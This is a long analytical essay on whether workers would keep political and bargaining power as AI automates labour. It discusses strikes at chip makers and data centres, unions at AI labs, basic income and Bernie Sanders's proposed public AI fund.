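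Resnikoff finds the same habit in recent AI products. Workers in the Philippines handled more than 70% of the orders taken by a supposedly AI-driven system at American drive-through restaurants. French supermarkets boasted of using AI to catch shoplifters while people in Madagascar watched the cameras for 90 to 100 euros a month. He also says workers in India tallied purchases at Amazon's till-free shops. Amazon disputes this and says the workers mainly labelled footage to improve the system and checked a minority of visits.

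Threats of automation can weaken workers even if the machines don't exist. Suppose each worker would gain $2,000 from a successful strike and lose $1,000 from a failed one. If they think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain $500 on average by striking. If talk of AI lowers their estimate to one in four, each expects to lose $250, so they stay at work. The sociologist Alex Hanna calls AI "a cudgel against the working class" in an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*. Hayes accepts that some people have already lost their jobs to AI, but thinks employers use it far more often to watch, control and devalue workers than to replace them.

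This is a good reply, though mostly about the present. People who warn about AGI should take it seriously, because an exaggerated warning could discourage a strike that workers would have won. But employers' threats to replace workers could be bluffs now and still become real later. Resnikoff was writing about chatbots that could not yet replace screenwriters, and finding hidden staff behind a product is little evidence of whether the next version will need them. He can point to a century of false predictions that machines would abolish work, but those machines each did a limited range of jobs, so the record is weaker evidence about a machine that could do every job.

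Hidden workers often have little leverage even while companies need them. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform that supplied labelled data to AI developers, stopped operating in Kenya, and its workers there lost their income almost overnight. The company could buy the same work in other countries.

In the Brave New Europe interview *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, Resnikoff welcomes technology for tasks that people would rather not do, but he wants workers to have a say over machines at work, including the right to refuse them. That right is worth winning before full automation, but afterwards an employer could replace anyone who tried to use it.

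### Will cheap labour hold automation back?

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav attributes the shortage of good jobs to slowing output growth rather than a sudden leap in technology. Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in productivity, or output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, employment rises by about 1%. If output growth then slows to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, employment falls by about 1% a year, even though productivity is rising only half as fast as before.

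Benanav thinks this happened in manufacturing after the early 1970s. More and more countries built factories to sell to the same world market. This put downward pressure on prices and profits, so firms invested less. Services could not replace industry as a source of rapid growth. Most people who lost factory work could not afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure and badly paid jobs. Benanav therefore expects underemployment rather than a world without workers.

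Low wages can also make automation unprofitable. Pompougnac points out that clothing companies moved their work to places such as Bangladesh, where labour is cheap and factories are barely automated, instead of replacing people with machines. The minimum wage for garment workers in Bangladesh rose to 12,500 taka a month in December 2023, then worth a little over $110. If a robot that replaced one sewing worker cost $300 a month to own and run, it would save a factory money in France but not in Dhaka.

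On this argument, full automation will not arrive under capitalism, or at least not soon. The argument depends on machines staying more expensive than people. If the cost of the robot halved every year, it would fall to $75 a month after two years, and no garment worker could live on less than that. Office work could change faster, because a company can run the same software in Dhaka and Paris without building a new machine for each desk. Benanav explains the decades before 2020 well, but investors have since put large sums into AI despite slow growth.

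Pompougnac also argues that more powerful models need a wider base of human labour. He cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli on the people who label data, filter content and rate a model's answers for a few cents a task. Pompougnac says AI companies book these payments as infrastructure rather than wages, which helps to prevent collective bargaining. Citing the World Bank, he puts the number of these workers in the hundreds of millions. The Bank's 2023 estimate of between 154 million and 435 million people covered online gig work of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many people AI needs. A better model also doesn't always need more people to rate its answers, since a computer can check some kinds of answer.

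In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, Balcazar uses the halting problem to argue that a workless future is impossible. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether it will eventually stop. But employers don't hire people to do that either. AGI has to match people at useful tasks, and people aren't known to escape any limit that Turing's proof places on those tasks.

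### Wages and skills

The economist Nuno Teles thinks the real danger of AI is lower wages, not mass unemployment. In his Jacobin article *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), he recalls that people blamed computers for unemployment in the 1990s and robots after 2013. He argues that recessions and austerity were the actual causes and that blaming machines made unemployment look natural. He regards the current alarm partly as marketing by AI companies that want to impress investors. Since companies are spending heavily on data centres, water and electricity, AI may be creating more jobs than it destroys.

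*A IA não está vindo para roubar nossos empregos*, the Portuguese translation of Teles's (2026) article, draws on an old dispute about whether new machinery creates enough work to make up for the jobs it replaces. Supporters of what Marx called the theory of compensation say it does, because people who lose their jobs can build the new machines or make the other things that customers buy with the money they save on cheaper goods. Teles explains that Marx rejected the argument about building machines because a capitalist buys a machine only if making it takes less labour than it saves. If a machine replaces 100 workers and takes 30 to build, the other 70 need work elsewhere. Marx accepted that they might find it in domestic service, public works or a growing industry, but he did not think the market guaranteed this.

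Teles worries more about the people who stay employed. Managers divide a skilled job into simple tasks, give some of them to AI, and pay less for the rest. A translator, for example, may become someone who corrects machine translations at a lower rate. Teles describes AI as imitating the capitalist division of labour rather than human intelligence. In *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?* (2026), the Marxist scholar Vivek Chibber thinks AI is unlikely to put people permanently out of work on a large scale, but will deepen inequality unless workers and the state fight back. The discussion covers what would happen if AI resembled earlier waves of technology.

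AGI would differ from them because it could replace the 100 workers in the example, build the next machines instead of the 30, and do whatever new work the other 70 might have found. Teles is describing the short term, and his account of wages and skills could be correct without answering the argument about leverage. It may even describe how workers become easier to replace. Once a manager has split a translator's job into checks that almost anyone can do, a strike by the translators costs the company less, and engineers have a simpler job to automate.

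### Does integrated production concentrate leverage?

The International Communist League, a Trotskyist organisation, argues most directly that workers will keep their power. It denies that AI is about to create a society without workers, whether a paradise or a dystopia. Data centres need construction crews, miners, truck drivers, electricity workers and technicians. As production becomes more integrated, the League argues, workers' leverage "does not disappear; it becomes more concentrated". In its view, workers lack the organisation and political consciousness to use that leverage.

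*Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from the League's American newspaper, Workers Vanguard, argues that people who build and run data centres have tremendous potential leverage because AI matters so much to the United States in its rivalry with China. It proposes that they organise the American South, where unions are weak, and demand that workers and local communities control AI.

The claim fits a partly automated economy, as the port example showed. Whether it fits the AI industry depends on what each group of workers could stop and how soon the owners would notice.

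| Workers | What a strike would stop | When owners would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | The supply of new chips | After weeks or months, because installed chips keep running |
| Power workers | Existing data centres, unless they have their own supply | Almost at once |
| Construction crews | New data centres | After weeks or months |
| Data-centre technicians | Repairs and upgrades | Gradually, as equipment fails |
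| AI laboratory staff | Work on the next models | After weeks or months, because released models keep running |

If companies have 100,000 AI chips and add 5,000 a month, a two-month stoppage at the chip plants leaves them with 100,000 instead of 110,000. They lose about 9% of the capacity they would have had. That is expensive, but they can still use AI to do other people's work during the strike.

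Strikes and strike threats at chip plants have had mixed results. In July 2024 more than 6,000 workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea began the company's longest strike up to then. Samsung said that production continued normally, helped by the machines that already carry silicon wafers from one step to the next in a modern plant. The strikers went back to work in early August without an agreement. A year later, unions threatened to strike at SK Hynix, which made much of the fast memory that AI chips need. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses and to remove the cap on them. Its workers knew that it could hardly risk disappointing its customers during the AI boom.

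Workers at TSMC in Taiwan may have the most leverage, because the company makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A long strike there would affect almost every AI developer. But TSMC has operated without a union, and its founder, Morris Chang, saw that as one reason for its success.

Power workers could act faster, though a general power cut would hurt hospitals and homes as well as data centres. French energy workers got around this problem during the 2023 pension strikes by reducing output at power stations and cutting off chosen targets, while supplying free or cheap electricity to places such as schools. The government still raised the pension age from 62 to 64. AI companies can also reduce their dependence on the public grid, as Elon Musk's xAI did by installing gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis.

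Technicians in data centres deal with frequent breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them and only three needed major manual work, so the repair crew had less leverage than one might expect from so many interruptions. But somebody still had to replace the broken parts eventually.

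Construction workers have more obvious leverage because the AI boom "can't be built without them", as Labor Notes puts it. Their unions have mostly used it to get more construction. Fortune (2026) reports that national unions negotiated labour agreements for an Oracle and OpenAI data centre in Michigan and another large project in Arizona. Unions also worked against a proposed halt to data-centre construction in Maine, which was later vetoed, and against a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy.

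The Michigan project divided the left. According to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, many residents opposed it and one state politician called it a betrayal of the working class, but the building unions' president attended the groundbreaking. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* describes a memo in which the electricians' union asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data centre construction. An electrician who has finally found steady, well-paid work has a sensible reason to do this, but the translators and clerks whom the finished data centre may replace belong to other unions or to none.

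Workers Vanguard recognises this split and hopes joint struggle can overcome it. Balcazar is less hopeful, because AI helps some workers and harms others. Still, unions have changed their positions before, and nothing in the technology forces electricians to side with their employers. Grigera, in *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, accepts that owners use AI to control workers but criticises the assumption that they always succeed. That is a fair warning against treating workers' defeat as certain while production still needs people.

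### Could AI laboratory staff stop the work?

AI researchers have shown that they can influence their employers' decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

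The OpenAI staff used their leverage to restore a chief executive, and their threat worked partly because another rich company was ready to hire them. Many also held shares in OpenAI, so they stood to gain from its growth. In Cohen's terms, they were essential producers but not needy, and they had a lot to lose.

Some researchers want a permanent organisation. In 2025 about 300 employees of Google DeepMind in London sought to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to the company's military connections and to its decision to drop a promise not to use AI for weapons. A union could make refusal safer, because managers can dismiss a few protesters more easily than a whole department. But one laboratory's staff would struggle to halt AI development alone, because its competitors would carry on. Staff at these laboratories are also building agents that take over research tasks, which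 weakens their threat to stop work.

### How long can a bottleneck protect workers?

The more workers win by using a strong bargaining position, the more reason their employer has to automate their jobs. Suppose it would cost $500 million to automate the work of a small crew whose strike could close a chain of power stations. If the crew uses its position to win an extra $20 million a year, the savings on those extra wages alone would take 25 years to cover the cost of automation. If it wins an extra $250 million a year, they would cover it in two.

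Workers at a bottleneck can put a ban on automation in their contract for as long as they can enforce it, as American dockers have done. They can also use the bottleneck to help other workers, but the history of the docks is discouraging. According to Labor Notes, the Pacific dockers' automation agreement split members into three tiers, and only the top tier got guaranteed jobs or payouts. Members of that tier felt little urgency to organise the inland warehouses where people now unpacked the containers. Peter Olney, who later worked as an organiser for the union, said the idea of following the work inland "fell by the wayside".

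Such a group is better placed to change who owns the machines than to keep collecting a toll on them, because a change of ownership might need only one successful struggle, while a toll lasts only as long as the bottleneck. But ten electricians can't take over an economy by themselves. They would need a wider movement that was ready before engineers, perhaps working faster with AI, found a way to replace them.

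The League's reply therefore holds as long as production needs some people whom owners can't quickly replace. To extend it to full automation, its supporters would have to show that some bottleneck can never be automated, which they can't do by pointing to the electricians and chip makers of 2026.

### Does AI make socialism easier?

Other Marxists welcome much of what AI can do. In August 2026 the Socialist Equality Party, an American Trotskyist party, unanimously adopted a resolution that centres its analysis of the crisis of capitalism on AI. World Socialist Web Site's *AI and the fight for socialism* (2026) credits AI with "immense liberating potential" because collective labour and humanity's accumulated knowledge produced it. The party blames layoffs, surveillance and AI-directed bombing on private ownership and rivalry between states. It treats hostility to the technology itself as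 a modern form of Luddism, after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

Some Marxist groups are less impressed. In *Beyond the Hype*, written for Socialist Alternative, another Trotskyist organisation, Costello (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" more of a clever marketing term than a description of a particular technology. Brice (2026) takes a middle position in *Is an eco-socialist AI possible?*, published in the Fourth International's magazine. He thinks AI as it is now developing is a product of class warfare, but that people could use the science behind it in other ways.

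AI might make a socialist economy easier to run. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not tell which way of making something would waste the least. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations that planning required. Friedrich Hayek had raised a harder problem, that much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who may not be able to write it down. AI systems that learn from examples could help with part of this problem, though they would not settle what people ought to want. If machines also did most of the work, socialists would need to worry less about who would do the unpleasant jobs.

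The resolution supports its view by quoting Leon Trotsky, who wrote in 1927 that "the wage-slave can only be freed through the machine." Trotsky was living in a state that had already expropriated its capitalists, and his problem was how to make a poor country productive. Better machines were an obvious answer to that problem. It is less obvious that they help workers win common ownership in the first place, and full automation could make that harder even while making socialism easier to run.

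The hope that AI will make capitalism less stable has a similar problem, because instability can weaken workers as well as owners. The resolution cites nearly 400,000 job cuts that American employers announced in the first five months of 2026, with AI as the leading reason given. Many people who lose their jobs will be angry, and some may become socialists, but mass unemployment can also make strikes harder to win. In March 1920, when unemployment in Germany was low, a general strike defeated a right-wing military coup within days. In July 1932, when capitalism was far less stable and more than five million Germans were registered as unemployed, the national government removed the elected government of Prussia by decree. Social Democratic and union leaders decided against a general strike, partly because so many people were available to take the strikers' jobs.

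Some socialists also doubt that public ownership would be enough to change what AI is for. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. It argues that investors build AI to make workers' knowledge cheaper and turn the savings on wages into profit. Suppose AI saves employers $10 billion in wages and all of it becomes profit for AI companies. The fund would own $5 billion of that profit, while workers would have lost $10 billion in pay. The fund would also earn more whenever companies replaced more workers. Full common ownership would avoid this conflict, because the public would receive the whole gain and could take it as shorter hours.

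The Socialist Equality Party accepts that AI could replace a great deal of labour and sees this as a reason to take AI over. The benefits it expects from common ownership would still be possible under full automation, and might even become more attractive. But the party expects the working class to carry out the takeover, so it has as much reason as anyone to want that to happen while employers still need workers.

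## What power would people have if nobody needed their work?

If full automation arrives while private owners still hold the machines, people can no longer strike, but they can still vote, go to court, boycott a company, riot, block a road, damage a machine or ask a soldier not to shoot. The argument that they would lose their leverage holds only if these powers fail as well.

*Poor People's Movements* (1977), a history of four American protest movements by the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, argues that what a group can win by refusing to cooperate depends on whether others need its cooperation, whether those others have anything to concede, and whether the group can protect itself from reprisals. Owners of a fully automated economy would have plenty to concede, but it is less clear what people could withhold from them or how people would protect themselves.

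| Source of power | What it rests on | What full automation would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Officials, courts and police who carry out the result | The legal right, but no strike to defend it |
| Shares and pensions | Courts that enforce the claims | The claims, for people who have them |
| Boycotts | Sellers who need their customers' money | Some power over single firms |
| Riots and blockades | The cost of disorder, and the difficulty of clearing a crowd | The cost, until machines can clear the crowd |
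| Sabotage | Access to machines that break | Fragile machines, but no workers inside the plant |
| Disobedience by soldiers and police | Rulers who need people to use force | Nothing, once machines can use force |

### Votes, pensions and boycotts

People can vote without a job, and Borretti calls retired people the most powerful group in every Western country. He thinks this kind of institutional inertia is the most likely reason people might keep their position after AGI. But he says retired people have power because the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos. Pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, there would be no working majority to support the people without jobs.

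Election results take effect because officials carry them out, and in a crisis somebody has to make them do so. German workers did this in 1920, when their general strike defeated a coup against the elected government. Even countries that needed their workers have often failed to protect their elections. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes of democratic erosion between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70% of which ended in full authoritarian rule. Most countries that lost democracy later regained it, especially in the last 30 years, but full automation puts this recovery in doubt. A state that taxed machines instead of people would also need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states already do.

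People might also live on what they own or on what the state has promised them, though the state's promise is weaker than ownership. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, paid into Social Security for 19 years. The government then deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions had not given him a property right to it.

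Shares are safer, because large owners rely on the same law as small ones. A billionaire who persuaded the courts to cancel pensioners' shares would make billionaires' shares less secure too. Small shareholders can also sometimes influence a company. The New Republic reports that in 2021 Engine No. 1, a tiny investment fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of the three largest American pension funds. But the richest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half own about 1%. Property law would therefore protect most people's savings but give them little say over the machines. Large owners can reduce that say further, for instance by issuing themselves stock with extra votes.

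Boycotts work when a seller can't replace the customers' money. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up most of the city's bus passengers when they stopped riding in December 1955, and the bus company lost a large part of its income for more than a year. After full automation, a boycott could still hurt a single firm, but owners as a group would lose little, as with the taxed owner's bread. The New Republic mentions that many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, but it rightly distinguishes consumer choice of this sort from organised political power.

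### Riots, blockades and sabotage

Piven and Cloward thought that people without jobs protest differently from workers because they have different things to withhold. Some poor people are so cut off from important institutions that they can withhold only "quiescence in civil life", which means they can riot.

Unemployed Americans won a good deal through disruption in the early 1930s. Crowds, often with Communist organisers, occupied relief offices until officials gave them money, and carried evicted families' furniture back indoors. When Chicago halved its relief payments in 1932, about 25,000 people marched, and the city quickly borrowed enough to restore the payments. The federal government began paying for relief on a large scale in 1933, and by early 1934 about 20 million people were receiving it. As the disorder subsided, the movement's leaders turned to building a national organisation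 that lobbied in Washington. In 1935 the government replaced direct federal relief with a jobs programme that never had places for most of the unemployed.

Franklin Roosevelt had reasons besides protest to spend money on relief. He had won the 1932 election by a landslide, and about a quarter of workers were unemployed. Piven and Cloward themselves argued that disruption works mainly when politicians fear losing a divided electorate. The unemployed therefore relied on votes as well as disorder, and the same tactics would work again only if both survived automation. Protesters would also need someone to pressure. A crowd could occupy a relief office because the people inside could grant relief, but it can't pressure a computer that sends payments to bank accounts.

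One part of Piven and Cloward's analysis is more hopeful. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they argued that governments keep relief low when there is little unrest, to push people into badly paid work. After full automation, nobody would need to push people into work, so owners would have one less reason to want relief kept low.

In *Riot. Strike. Riot* (2016), the American poet and scholar Joshua Clover describes a strike as a fight over the price of labour and a riot as a fight over the price of goods. Before industry spread, hungry crowds stopped grain carts and forced merchants to sell at a price the crowd thought fair. Strikes then became the main form of struggle until about the 1970s. Clover argues that riots returned, along with blockades, as factories shed workers, because people with no production to stop can still interrupt the movement of goods. In November 2011 thousands of supporters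 of the Occupy movement shut the port of Oakland, California, for a night, though most of them didn't work there.

A blockade could still hurt owners after full automation. A lorry that can't reach the factory costs its owner money whether or not it has a driver, and blockaders with no jobs lose no wages while they wait. But a blockade is easier to break than a strike. Police can end a blockade by removing people from the road, but if they drag a striking electrician out of bed, they still have to get the electrician to do skilled work. Whether blockades keep their power therefore depends mostly on whether people or machines remove the blockaders, and on what they would do to clear the road.

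Clover's rioters belong largely to the surplus population. Endnotes, a communist group that publishes a journal of the same name, argued in *Misery and Debt* (2010) that capitalism tends to produce such people permanently, not only in slumps. But in *An Identical Abject-Subject?* (2015) the group denied that these people form a new revolutionary subject. A street trader, a prisoner and a graduate doing odd jobs have little in common except that capital has little use for them. People divided by jobs, race and legal status have no obvious basis for acting together, which Endnotes calls the composition problem.

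Full automation might solve part of that problem. Lawyers and engineers would join the surplus population, so the old division between people with steady jobs and people without them would disappear. The New Republic expresses hope that shared displacement will create a new solidarity, but warns that scattered professionals may lose their jobs before they can organise. Even if they did organise, they would have solved only the problem of unity. Medieval peasants, who rebelled repeatedly and understood their grievances well, also had leverage because lords needed every harvest.

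Sabotage needs far fewer people. In March 2024 arsonists set fire to an electricity pylon near Tesla's factory outside Berlin and stopped production for about a week. A factory without workers would be just as vulnerable to a power cut, although it would have no disgruntled employees who knew which part to break. The larger difficulty is turning damage into leverage. A union can promise that work will resume if the employer pays, but scattered saboteurs can't promise that the attacks will stop, so an owner gains little by conceding. Power cuts also harm the neighbours, and a government can use the fear of more attacks to justify watching everyone. Borretti expects AGI to make such surveillance cheap, with a highly capable analyst assigned to each person.

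### Would soldiers and police still refuse?

Most of these powers depend on somebody deciding not to use force. Mass protests have brought down many governments this way. Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

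Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police disobeyed on a large scale, which happened in 52% of the successes. In a statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times higher with such defections. A campaign with a 20% chance of success without them would have a 92% chance with them. The sample is small, and the study doesn't claim to prove causation, since soldiers may also desert a government because it is already losing. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes came without such defections, sometimes because civil servants changed sides instead.

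Chenoweth later became known for the "3.5% rule", the observation that no government had survived a campaign that drew at least 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States this would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency rather than a law. A movement in Bahrain failed after 2011 even though more than 6% of the population had joined it, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%.

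According to *3.5% rule*, the political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that the original data leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. He also thinks it omits unarmed violence, such as fighting with sticks and burning cars, that helped some revolutions win. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the data. Commons Library includes Chenoweth's warning that findings about changing governments may not apply to movements with other aims. A movement to take over privately owned machines would be one of these.

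Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded up to 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. Harvard's Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. Their average peak size had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and they relied too much on marches organised quickly online. More recently, in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth put more emphasis on opponents' growing skill at defeating all kinds of mass movement. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, likewise thinks governments have more capacity for surveillance and repression than at almost any time in history.

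If Chenoweth's earlier explanation is right, movements could recover by organising better. But the accompanying advice is to use general strikes and stay-at-home protests, which disrupt the economy more than marches do, and full automation would make that advice useless. Many past successes also depended on labour. White business owners in South Africa turned against apartheid partly because of strikes by the Black workers they relied on, and Iranian oil workers helped to bring down the Shah. There is no data on mass movements in a country that doesn't need its workers, and the existing figures probably overstate how well such movements would do.

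One reason soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd is that it may include their relatives and neighbours, a concern that wouldn't stop an armed drone. Machines wouldn't need to replace every soldier to make refusal much less effective. Suppose a government has 100,000 soldiers and can trust only one in a hundred. Those thousand loyal soldiers couldn't hold a capital city alone, but they might if each could direct a hundred armed machines. The government could choose them carefully and pay them very well.

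AI could help protesters as well. *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* reports Chenoweth's view that people-power movements have always exploited and adapted to new technology, and that cheap AI might help them plan and expose abuses. This would improve their coordination, but it wouldn't give a crowd any way to persuade a machine that follows its owner's orders.

### Why owners might take a basic income back

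People who expect to lose these powers could try to win a lasting settlement first. The most popular proposal is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. But owners may promise it under threat, then break the promise once the threat has passed, which economists call a commitment problem.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this problem in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution, perhaps during a war or a slump. The elite can use force, promise to share its wealth, or give the majority the vote. If it only promises to share, it will still make the decisions after the threat passes. If the threat returns in one year out of five and the elite pays only when it has to, a promised $20,000 a year will average $4,000 in future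 years. The majority can anticipate this and may revolt anyway. Extending the vote is more convincing because it lets the majority set taxes even in years when it can't threaten a revolution.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, workers who can threaten the elite nearly all the time can accept its promises, because they will be able to enforce them. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced welfare payments without full democracy. By the same logic, workers whose power is about to end should be much less willing to accept promises and should insist on changing who makes the decisions. Critics of the theory point to other reasons for extending the vote, including rivalry between parties and the demands of a growing middle class that wanted protection from the state, but the commitment problem remains whichever explanation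 of the nineteenth-century reforms is right.

Suppose workers win a basic income of $20,000 a year for 100 million people, which costs owners $2 trillion a year. Halving it would save owners $1 trillion a year. Workers threaten a 60-day general strike in any year that owners pay only half. As long as nobody can replace the strikers, the strike would cost owners $50 billion a day, or $3 trillion in total. As machines become able to keep more of the economy running, the strike would cost owners less, but halving the income would still save them $1 trillion a year.

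| Output machines can maintain during a strike | Cost of the strike to owners | Saving from halving the income | Owners' net result from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 trillion | $1 trillion | Lose $2 trillion |
| Half | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion | Lose $0.5 trillion |
| Two thirds | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Break even |
| Nine tenths | $0.3 trillion | $1 trillion | Gain $0.7 trillion |
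| All | $0 | $1 trillion | Gain $1 trillion |

The promise becomes unsafe once machines can cover more than two thirds of output, well before full automation. Workers at bottlenecks could defend it for longer if they were willing to strike for everyone else. Owners who understood the table might readily grant a basic income, since they would expect to pay it in full for only a few years and it would reduce the pressure on them while they automated.

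Owners might also keep paying out of decency or fear of disorder. If automation made them ten times richer, $1 trillion would matter much less to them, and many might rather pay than fight over it. Any of these motives could last for generations, but if they faded, the recipients would have no way to make owners keep paying. The Marxist essay *AI and the Crisis of the Wage Form* describes a payment that arrives after people have lost their bargaining power as "the socialization of dependency".

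### Would a public fund be safer?

A basic income depends on owners handing over money every year, whereas a public body that holds shares keeps receiving its part of the profits until somebody takes the shares away. If the shares carry votes, the public body also has some control over what the companies do.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, is the best-known proposal of this kind. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund. According to the bill's summary, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including ones that reach that size later. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the commission would include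 labour representatives and experts in AI safety.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. Those payments would leave none of the dividend for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, the fund would need to be worth about $136 trillion, roughly nineteen times as much. It might grow that large if AI companies took over most of the economy, but at first the dividend would replace very few people's wages.

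A public fund's votes could matter more than its dividend. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the government to have as many seats on each board as the other shareholders, so that it could block harmful decisions. A fund with exactly half the votes could stop a company from automating its safety staff or arming its robots, but it would need support from some private shareholders to pass a plan of its own.

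The public would exercise this power only through politicians and the people they appoint. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent federal commissions, including the one that oversees union elections, so rules about a commission's independence may offer limited protection. Public stakes can also escape scrutiny. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) says that the government's recent investments lack the special inspector and congressional panel that supervised the 2008 bank rescue. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and give the government a reason to help the company grow. Owning half the stock would give the government a much stronger reason, and commissioners might hesitate to slow a company whose profits paid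 for everyone's dividend.

Owners would try to stop the transfer of shares to a public fund. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The property rights that would protect a pensioner's shares after full automation also make it harder for the public to acquire shares beforehand. If the fund survived in court, a later Congress could still abolish it or sell its holdings.

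Sweden tried something similar when its workers had far more leverage than Americans have now. In 1976 the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares every year to funds controlled by workers. The funds would eventually have owned most of Swedish industry. Business owners campaigned fiercely against the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that winter. A conservative government won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, although more than four fifths of employees belonged to unions. The unions could have called a general strike but chose not to, because the funds had never been very popular even among union members.

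Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, has lasted longer. The state constitution has protected the fund's capital since 1976, and the state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. But in 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The constitution protected the capital better than ordinary law protected the dividend, and Alaskans could still vote against politicians who spent the capital.

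Both cases suggest that a fund lasts when many people would notice its loss and could punish whoever caused it. Ownership is harder to take away than a yearly payment, because an opponent has to pass a law or seize something instead of just paying less, but somebody still has to defend it. Unlike a basic income, holding half the votes in AI companies would at least give the public a say in whether those companies built machines that could replace soldiers and police.

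### Do socialists have to win first?

In Borretti's theory, a group can have political power only if it can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold work that the state needs. He applies this to modern France, where services make up about 80% of the economy but workers in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. On his account, an office worker's rights depend partly on lorry drivers and dockers being able to do this. He admits that the theory is hard to test, because it predicts that democracies will look healthy until AGI replaces the last essential workers.

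The theory seems too strict, since rights often outlive the power that won them. The British royal family lost control of the government long ago but has kept its palaces. Disabled people and children have legal protections that they could never have won by striking or fighting. But these rights cost powerful people little compared with what they own, and much of the public would object to removing them. After full automation, food and housing for everyone might also be a small expense for owners, but a right to vote on who owns the machines would threaten everything they had. People without leverage could therefore keep a comfortable income for a long time while losing the power to bring in socialism.

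The argument is about labour, but it also depends heavily on premise 5, that owners will control the other means people could use against them. If machines did all productive work but soldiers and police were still human, an unemployed majority could vote to take over the machines and might well succeed. That majority would be close to powerless only if owners could also use force without needing many people. Socialists would therefore have until both work and force are automated, although losing the power to strike would make it harder to stop the automation of force.

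Socialists would be unwise to plan on winning after that point. They could still win if the owners split, or if a government already under popular control had built the machines to obey elected bodies, but they could not arrange either by then. A deadline could also push workers to attempt a revolution before they have majority support, and they may lose and give owners a reason to automate faster. The commitment problem favours aims that workers can reach sooner and that make later defeats less likely, such as voting shares in AI companies and a legal requirement for human soldiers. Once workers have these, they can use them to defend their other gains.

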